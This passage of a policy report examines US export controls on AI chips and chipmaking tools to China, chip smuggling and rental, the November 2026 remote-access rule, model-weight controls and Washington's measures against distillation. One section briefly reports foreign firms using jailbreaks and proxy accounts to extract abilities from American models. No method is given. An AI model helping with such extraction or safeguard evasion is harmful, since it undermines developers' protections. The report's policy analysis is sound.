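The middle two figures come from Kuai Keji's *出口管制埋下伏笔！* (2026), a Chinese technology news report that puts Huawei at 20 percent in 2025 and 28 percent in the first half of 2026. It also cites a forecast that Chinese chips would take nearly 90 percent of the market in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. For the forecast to hold, the market would have had to be at least 2.4 times as large in the second half of the year as in the first, even if Nvidia had sold nothing after June.

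Jensen Huang said Nvidia's market share in China had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). Zero is too low for part of 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in its third quarter, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), while Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips for the year, an average of $3 billion a quarter. But about 600,000 H200s were reportedly stuck in Hong Kong, so some of the chips Nvidia sold may never have reached a Chinese data centre. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November.

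Official sales figures also leave out smuggled chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.25 kilowatts each, that would be 1.2 million H100s, more computing power than Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

Chinese companies switched from Nvidia mainly because they couldn't count on getting its chips, so the fall in Nvidia's share doesn't show that CANN has beaten CUDA. Epoch AI calculates that, on paper, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so few customers would choose the Huawei chip for training on price alone. But once customers have paid to move their code to CANN, they have less reason to move back. If Nvidia returned to the Chinese market in a few years, Huawei would benefit from some of the switching costs that used to protect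 Nvidia.

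## What have export controls on chips and chipmaking tools achieved?

Export controls have left China with much less computing power than it would probably have bought otherwise, and they have helped keep its best chip factories at about 7 nanometres. They haven't stopped Chinese companies from training models only months behind the American leaders, largely because those companies kept getting American chips in other ways. The controls have also pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers, but Beijing had started building its own chip industry years earlier.

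### Why restrict both chips and tools?

BIS's licensing rules cover American goods and foreign goods that contain enough American parts or are made with American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, for example, but National Law Review (2026) explains that such chips stay under American rules even after another company builds them into a server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 aim to stop China from buying advanced chips and from making them. A ban on chips reduces what a rival can use the following year. A ban on chipmaking tools takes longer to have an effect, because factories keep the machines they already have.

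Suppose a country has 2 million AI chips, imports 1 million a year and makes 500,000. If imports stop, it has 2.5 million chips after a year instead of 3.5 million. If it can't buy new tools, it still makes 500,000 chips that year. But if new tools would have let it double its output every year, then after three years without them it is making 500,000 chips a year instead of 4 million.

The bans on chips and chipmaking tools each make up for a weakness in the other. If the United States banned only chips, Chinese chipmakers would have a guaranteed market and could buy the tools to supply it. If it banned only tools, Chinese AI companies could import all the chips they could afford.

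### From EUV machines to the H200

In 2019 ASML had a Chinese customer for an EUV machine. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale under US rules. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that opposes further legislation, US secretary of state Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. They let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

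| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks sales of EUV machines to China |
| 2020 | The US applies its rule on foreign-made goods to Huawei |
| October 2022 | The US bans AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, and restricts tools for making advanced chips |
| 2023 | The US ends sales of the A800 and H800, and the Netherlands restricts the best DUV machines |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
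| January 2025 | The US tells chip factories to check their customers, and issues a worldwide licensing system that it abandons in May |
| December 2025 | The US approves sales of Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | The US restricts the renting of chips in other countries |

Several of these steps closed gaps that earlier ones had left. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the 2022 limits, so BIS changed the limits a year later. BIS did not restrict high-bandwidth memory until 2 December 2024, when it also extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted the world's countries into tiers. The Trump administration dropped it after protests from companies and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim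 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The largest loosening of the controls was the approval of H200 sales to China on 8 December 2025. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China until then. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that 3 million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any single year before 2028 or 2029.

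Actual sales were far smaller than the 750,000 chips a quarter in McGuire's scenario. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the three months to October 2026, or about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The government took a 25 percent charge and limited Chinese sales to half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, estimated that these terms would allow about 900,000 chips, according to the forum post *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*.

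### How Chinese companies got chips anyway

Chinese companies have used five main routes around the controls. The estimates differ a good deal in quality.

| Route | Estimated size | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits | 790,000 A800s and H800s | Before the 2023 ban |
| Buying weaker chips after that ban | 1.9 million H20s and B20s (projection) | 2024–25 |
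| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | To the end of 2025 |
| Ordering from TSMC through front companies | Nearly 3 million dies for Huawei | 2023–24 |
| Renting chips abroad | A quarter of China's AI computing power (forecast) | End of 2026 |

The first two rows, both from CSIS, describe legal purchases. If all 1.9 million of the later chips were H20s, they would provide less than 300,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling probably gave China more than twice that much computing power.

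Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on tools, buying the most in the years when governments were tightening controls on them. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). By one estimate it cites, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

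The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power. Nanos and colleagues' later figure of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents is in the upper part of the same range.

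There is other evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it gives no precise total. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities some sellers stated implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. A gap in trade statistics may also reflect smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the difference would buy about 100,000 chips.

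Huawei used front companies to get TSMC to make its dies. McGuire thinks that most or even all of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips may contain TSMC dies, in which case Chinese factories contributed much less than Huawei's sales suggested. The United States responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a factory to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS trusts the designer or the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to show otherwise. It also affects friendly countries, since Israeli designers can't get automatic approval.

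Renting was mostly legal until November 2026. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP) expects rentals to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents of its own at the end of 2025, and Chinese designers should add about 1.1 million in 2026. If rented chips make up a quarter of the total, they provide roughly another million, nearly as much as Chinese designers should add that year.

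American officials had known about the rentals for years. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests the officials may have had reasons to allow them. Rentals let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud companies, and gave Washington something to withdraw later.

Renting chips and smuggling them are sometimes hard to tell apart. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips from those deals may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

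### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre in any foreign country has needed an American licence if they know that the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It goes by where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

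The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). For one chip, the formula is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds to 750. The number is lower for newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

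A company can still do useful work with 750 H100s. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, and would take about five months on 750 H100s. But the leading American companies train on clusters more than a hundred times as large. A Chinese company that stays under the limit could experiment, train smaller models or serve several million users, but couldn't train a competitive flagship model in a reasonable time.

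Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. Sites with no such link seem to count separately. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips at each of ten sites and use them to answer customers' questions, which doesn't require the sites to work together. Training one large model on all 7,000 chips would require linking the sites, so I expect the rule to restrict training more than inference.

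BIS also tried to address customers who hide their identity. An exporter must find out whether the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't give enough information, that is a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping. A data centre that later starts renting chips to a Chinese company needs permission for the change of use, even if it bought the chips for another customer. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The only exclusion is for systems that do nothing but recommend products or content, such as those online shops use.

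A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies that BIS has already approved. BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

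The new rule may be open to a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this power. BIS now says that some rentals already broke its older rules, for example where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises the companies involved to report themselves.

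Data centres inside the United States may be a gap in the controls. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that BIS has few tools there, because selling a chip to an American company at home isn't an export.

### How much have the controls hurt China?

Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. If China still bought that share, it would get roughly 4.6 million to 5.8 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia's expected output in 2026. All Chinese designers together will make about 1.1 million that year. Chinese companies might not have been able to afford that many Nvidia chips, and their government might have discouraged them from buying, but even half as many would be about twice what China will make itself.

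Controls on chipmaking tools have made it harder for Chinese factories to produce advanced chips. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made on SMIC's DUV machines at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80, Hindustan Times reports. SMIC therefore has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. David Dai of Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. That may be slightly too strong, since SMIC plans a process about 20 percent denser. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the main effect as higher cost, which matters most at the very large scale that leading models require.

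Chinese companies say they are short of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper of December 2025. Companies might prefer to blame their chips instead of their researchers, so their actions are better evidence than their statements. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot came close to the limit of its servers and stopped accepting new subscriptions while it added capacity. Moonshot was turning away paying customers, so its shortage was probably real.

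Chinese companies are also short of money. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, and Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire attributes the difference to the lack of chips for Chinese companies to buy. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that limited capital and compute had led Chinese companies to concentrate on efficient models and practical uses.

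The clearest prediction comes from people familiar with Moonshot, who said in The Business Times that its major releases would come 12 months or more apart instead of six if it lost all its foreign computing power. If each release were five months behind the leader on the day it came out, as Kimi K2.6 was, a six-month gap between releases would let the lag grow to 11 months, with an average of eight. A 12-month gap would let it grow to 17 months, with an average of 11.

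So the delay would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, or more if its new models were also worse at release. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other companies release models in between. Moonshot also has a reason to make the controls sound harmful, and it was describing a complete loss of access, which the rule doesn't impose.

The rental market reacted within days. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centres began asking American companies to take the place of their Chinese customers. The price drop could have other causes, but the search for new customers suggests that the data centres expected the rule to affect their business.

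Chinese models have nonetheless stayed close, with an average lag of seven months since 2023. But the Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were mostly using American chips, so I don't think the record supports Chatham House's view that DeepSeek's success is a sign that chips no longer decide the contest. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. His claim rests on his own research, described in a social media post, but it is consistent with the estimates of chip smuggling and renting.

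The controls have therefore affected the number of chips in China more than the quality of its best models. The November rule is the first serious test of closing the largest legal route.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Opponents argue that export controls give China a reason to replace the technology it can't buy. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, compares the controls to a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He also cites Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China, which rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

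The satellite comparison is only partly convincing. European companies could already build good satellites in 1998, so customers could buy from them instead. China can't yet build a commercial EUV machine, and its own chips provide only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power.

The objection also depends on what China would have done without the controls, and China was planning to expand its chip industry long before they began in October 2022. The government set up its main chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, roughly $22 billion at the time. Its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan called for 40 percent of core components and materials to be Chinese by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The fund's second phase, in October 2019, had 204 billion yuan, 47 percent more than the first. The third, in May 2024, after the controls had begun, had 344 billion yuan, 69 percent more than the second.

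That suggests the controls increased the spending but didn't start it. The comparison is imperfect, because local governments and banks also spend heavily on chips. The second phase also came five months after the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist. Only the first phase and the 2015 plan came before American pressure, but they show that the Chinese government had already set its goal.

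Chinese chipmakers seem to have changed their behavior more than the government has. Domestic suppliers' share of China's chipmaking-tool market rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to a Bernstein estimate reported by Hindustan Times. Chinese toolmakers need those orders because they learn from seeing their machines work in real factories. The controls probably contributed to the shift toward domestic suppliers, since a factory that fears losing its foreign supplier has a strong reason to try a local one.

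China's restrictions on buying the H200 also suggest that its government wants independence even when that means having less computing power. In December 2025, McGuire thought China's refusal to import the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, but the government later restricted the better ones too.

The objection that export controls help Chinese competitors is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on tools. A chip ban leads customers who would otherwise choose Nvidia to buy from Huawei. A tool ban also helps Chinese toolmakers, but it limits how many chips Huawei can make for those customers in the meantime. Selling China more DUV machines might slow the development of Chinese ones, but it would let SMIC produce more AI chips now.

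Even if the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency, they could be worthwhile. Suppose China would have had its own advanced chip industry by 2040 without them, and will have one by 2036 with them. The United States would then give up four years of leverage and sales in the late 2030s in exchange for a larger lead from 2022 to 2036. Anyone who expects AI to change the balance of power within the next few years should accept that trade, but there is much less reason to accept it if AI is expected to spread over decades.

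### The MATCH Act

Congress is close to extending the tool controls. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, including models the Dutch government still allows, and would specifically target factories linked to SMIC, Huawei and the large Chinese memory makers. The United States would first ask its allies to adopt matching rules. Under the Senate version, they would have 150 days, extendable by up to 90, after which the Commerce Department would have to impose American restrictions on their companies' machines, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

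The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Earlier versions would have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators had softened this important provision to let the company ask for permission.

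Two other measures are attached to the same defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It also covers renting, which might settle some of the doubts about the November rule. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's chip-location software.

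The Dutch government has lobbied openly against the MATCH Act. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was trying to stop it, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. The European Union and Germany have also objected. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis complaining that Washington wants to stop European machine sales while allowing American companies to sell AI chips to China. The Overwatch Act would address only part of that complaint, because it wouldn't ban the H200.

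In July, the Chinese government denounced all three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The claim has some merit, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines.

ASML would also lose revenue, some of which funds its research. It expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29 percent in 2025, and China's share of sales is even larger at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, who has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, argues that it would make China develop competing machines faster. A lithography expert who writes as Lithos Graphein warns of one way this could happen. If ASML had to stop servicing its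 machines, Shanghai Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data, which would give China the tacit knowledge it lacks. The softened bill could have the same result if American officials grant few servicing permits.

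## Can governments control code, weights and model outputs?

Governments can make it harder to steal a model's weights and riskier to copy its answers, but they can't take back anything that has already gotten out. American export law mostly doesn't restrict published software. In November 2026 the United States repealed its only direct export control on model weights, which it had never enforced. As of December 2026, its measures against distillation still consist mainly of warnings, voluntary cooperation and unfinished bills.

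### The encryption precedent

For most of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required an arms licence. Officials routinely approved only weak versions, with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 computers to try possible values and found a 40-bit key in eight days. Americans could buy software with 128-bit keys, which would have taken the same computers 2^88 times as long to break.

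In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, because US export rules didn't restrict books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into a working program.

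Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 for requiring him to get a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, but before it could, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and let people put encryption source code online if they notified officials. Bernstein's case therefore left no binding precedent, although another appeals court ruled a few months later that source code is protected speech.

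The lawsuits were only one reason for the change. The controls were also costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone who wanted it. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 foreign countries.

### How far does this apply to AI models?

Like PGP, open-weight models can spread from a single upload and have foreign alternatives. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if the United States banned the publication of American weights, foreign users would mostly download Chinese ones instead.

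Closed models differ from PGP mainly because their owners want to keep them secret. Zimmermann, PGP's author, wanted everyone to have the program, so the government had to act against him. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose money if their weights leaked, so they share a government's interest in protecting them. A large model also needs a rack of expensive chips, whereas PGP ran on a home computer, so control over chips still limits what a rival can do with a stolen model.

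Delaying a rival's access also matters more for AI than it did for encryption software. Encryption software that reached a foreign army a year late was still nearly as useful, but a model that arrives a year late may be worse than what the rival can already build. A control on AI that eventually fails could therefore still be worthwhile, at least for skills that newer models make obsolete.

The free-speech argument is probably weaker for weights than for source code. Bernstein won his early rulings partly because programmers read source code to exchange ideas. People don't read weights this way, because a model can have a trillion of them. But they do learn a good deal by studying published weights, and American courts have not yet settled whether weights are protected speech.

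### What export law covers now

Under US export regulations, software counts as "published" if its author has made it available to the public without limiting how people pass it on. Published software is mostly outside the rules. A company that posts a model's weights for anyone to download therefore doesn't need a licence, even though Chinese military researchers can download them.

A company may need a licence to share unpublished technology even within the United States. If it gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, a chip-equipment maker in California may need a licence before it shows certain designs to a Chinese engineer it employs, unless the engineer is a permanent resident. The rule applies only to technology that needs a licence for export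 to that country. Since the repeal of the weights control, a general-purpose language model usually doesn't need one.

These rules mostly do not cover distillation, because the customer receives text, not the model. Measures against it therefore rely on contracts, blacklists and sanctions.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the one attempt to control weights directly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes three parts, covering chips, model weights and secure storage. The second part added entry 4E091 to the control list for what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Dual-use means having both civilian and military uses.

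The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Sending those models' weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies made with American chips. It exempted open models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one, since a rival could download something better.

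Because open models were exempt, a company would have needed a licence to put its weights in one guarded data centre in India, for example, but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS accepted this because it thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. The companies with the most valuable weights were also unlikely to publish them just to avoid applying for a licence.

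Industry objected mostly to the chip controls. In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Nvidia's Ned Finkle complained that the rule would cover technology already found in gaming computers. A trade group for software and AI companies warned that it would discourage foreigners from using American technology. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but shortly before then the head of BIS told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. So nobody knows whether BIS could have caught a company that sent weights abroad without a licence.

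The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS repealed it, including 4E091 and the claim over foreign-made weights, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. BIS replaced the worldwide chip licensing system with narrower hardware controls but did not replace the weights control.

Officials may have dropped the control on model weights, entry 4E091, because they think hardware is the only practical thing to control, or simply because the entry was part of a rule the Trump administration disliked. But BIS was rewriting the regulations anyway and could have kept the entry if it had thought it important. The entry would have done little against theft, since spies don't apply for licences and stealing trade secrets is already a crime. The government gave up direct control over where companies keep their weights abroad. It keeps some indirect influence,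 because foreign data centres need chips and BIS can attach security conditions when it licenses them.

The new chip rule also extends to some models. If a data centre rents chips to a customer outside China, and that customer trains a model for a Chinese company or provides one to it, BIS counts this as computing power for the Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. So a chip exporter may have to ask what its customer's customers do with their models.

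### Washington's measures against distillation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent government agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it he accuses foreign companies, mostly Chinese, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to extract abilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He tells agencies to share information with American companies, help them develop defences and look for ways to hold those who extract these abilities accountable.

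Kratsios accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of AI development. His memorandum created no penalties. The think tank IAPS, which had proposed sanctions in *AI Distillation Attacks*, afterwards urged the White House to name the legal powers it meant to use.

A bill in Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would grant some of those powers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the day before the memorandum came out. The State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that distil American closed models without permission, along with the brokers who sell them accounts. The government would publish a list of offenders and could blacklist or sanction them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The group argues that distillation is a loophole in the chip controls.

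As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised use of a closed model to build or improve another one, if the user evades access restrictions, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such training. Officials may infer the user's purpose from the number, timing and pattern of their queries.

A company's contract would therefore partly decide what counts as an attack. The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person, from any country, who carries out such an attack. Read literally, the definition could put a Japanese university in the same category as Alibaba if it trained a small research model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms. Officials would probably not punish the university, but its lawyers might not want to rely on that.

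H.R. 8283 had not become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), because a longer American lead would, Hansen argued, give companies more time to make their models safe. The bill isn't among the three chip and tool measures that Eastland reports lawmakers have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

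A later and milder bill would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) quotes Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman who sponsored the bill with others. He fears that China is deliberately staying 6 to 12 months behind at 5 to 10 percent of the cost, and will spend heavily once the American market falters. There isn't much evidence of such a plan, and China's spending on chips suggests it would like to go faster. But the cost advantage he describes is real if distillation works as well as he thinks.

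### Would blacklisting or sanctions work?

On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted anyone over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In November BIS blacklisted the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other companies from Southeast Asia after an investigation into suspected chip smuggling by Megaspeed.

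The blacklist is BIS's Entity List. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed company anything the regulations cover, and BIS normally refuses. IAPS argues that distillers knowingly break American companies' terms of service because getting caught has few consequences, and that blacklisting them would change this.

Z.ai's experience suggests that blacklisting alone has little effect. BIS put the company, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military modernise. It has since released some of the best open-weight models and, according to Anthropic, kept distilling Claude. A listing stops exports to a company but doesn't prevent it from renting chips abroad or opening accounts under false names. The November chip rule makes such rentals harder.

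Financial sanctions could hurt more, because they can cut a company off from American banks and customers. IAPS suggests using a 2022 law on the theft of trade secrets, which requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on offenders. The government first used the law in February 2026. IAPS acknowledges that applying it to distillation would be legally new. A company that sells millions of answers to customers may find it hard to argue that those answers are secret. Reasoning that the company hides from customers is more likely to qualify as a trade secret. VOA reports that OpenAI stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

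Copyright doesn't help much either, because US law protects works by human authors and mostly excludes text a model wrote on its own.

### Information-sharing between companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Frontier Model Forum to share warnings about distillation. This should help because the same brokers can sell access to several companies' models. In Anthropic's February case, one proxy network was linked to about 20,000 of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If one company recognises such a network, the others can look for the same payment details and internet addresses.

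Toner says the companies' lawyers advise them to limit this cooperation, because competitors who coordinate too closely can break antitrust law. She wants the Justice Department to make clear that they may work together on security. Doing so would cost little and wouldn't require proof that a particular Chinese company broke the law. It would also help against hackers and other misuse, whereas a policy aimed only at distillation could take staff away from detecting cyberattacks.

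### China's reply and the critics

On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations as baseless and called the American approach "AI hegemony". It said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and warned of countermeasures if the United States imposed sanctions, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

Diplomacy has achieved little so far. The State Department told its embassies to raise the issue with other governments. Chinese officials, who call distillation a standard technique, made no concrete commitments at the July talks in Chengdu. The Straits Times reports that some Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. That suggests the threats have made at least some of them nervous.

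Chinese academics make a fuller case in Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). They point out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the well-known models Alpaca and Vicuna by training on outputs from OpenAI's models, and that nobody called it theft. They also mention Composer 2, which the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That example is weak because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to build on.

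Their best example is Anthropic's record. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In the same case, a judge had found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use. American companies rely on that principle, so it is awkward for them to argue that training on their models' outputs is theft. They can still object to false identities and broken contracts, which is a narrower and stronger complaint.

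Some American critics agree that large-scale distillation is a problem but worry about the proposed remedy. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably too weak, but wants H.R. 8283 changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Academics often train small models on the outputs of large ones, and Toner notes that companies usually tolerate this if the resulting model won't compete with their products. A narrower bill could exempt such work instead of leaving it to each company's terms.

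Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List wouldn't stop them from downloading its weights, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it. Financial sanctions ban a wider range of dealings, and a cautious start-up might drop a sanctioned company's free model even if using it remained legal.

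### What must developers do to protect weights?

Companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but a theft can harm people who aren't their customers, so a company left to itself may spend too little on security. Lawmakers have so far asked for fairly general precautions.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the hardware that holds them |
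| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights |
| US executive order of 2 June | In force, voluntary for developers | Agencies set up early government access to new models, for up to 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Plans for severe risks, incident reports and outside reviews |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in the House | Government review of powerful models before release |

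The EU imposes the most direct duty but does not define "adequate". Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code under which they should name the attackers they intend to stop. The code exempts models weaker than one people can already download, much as 4E091 did.

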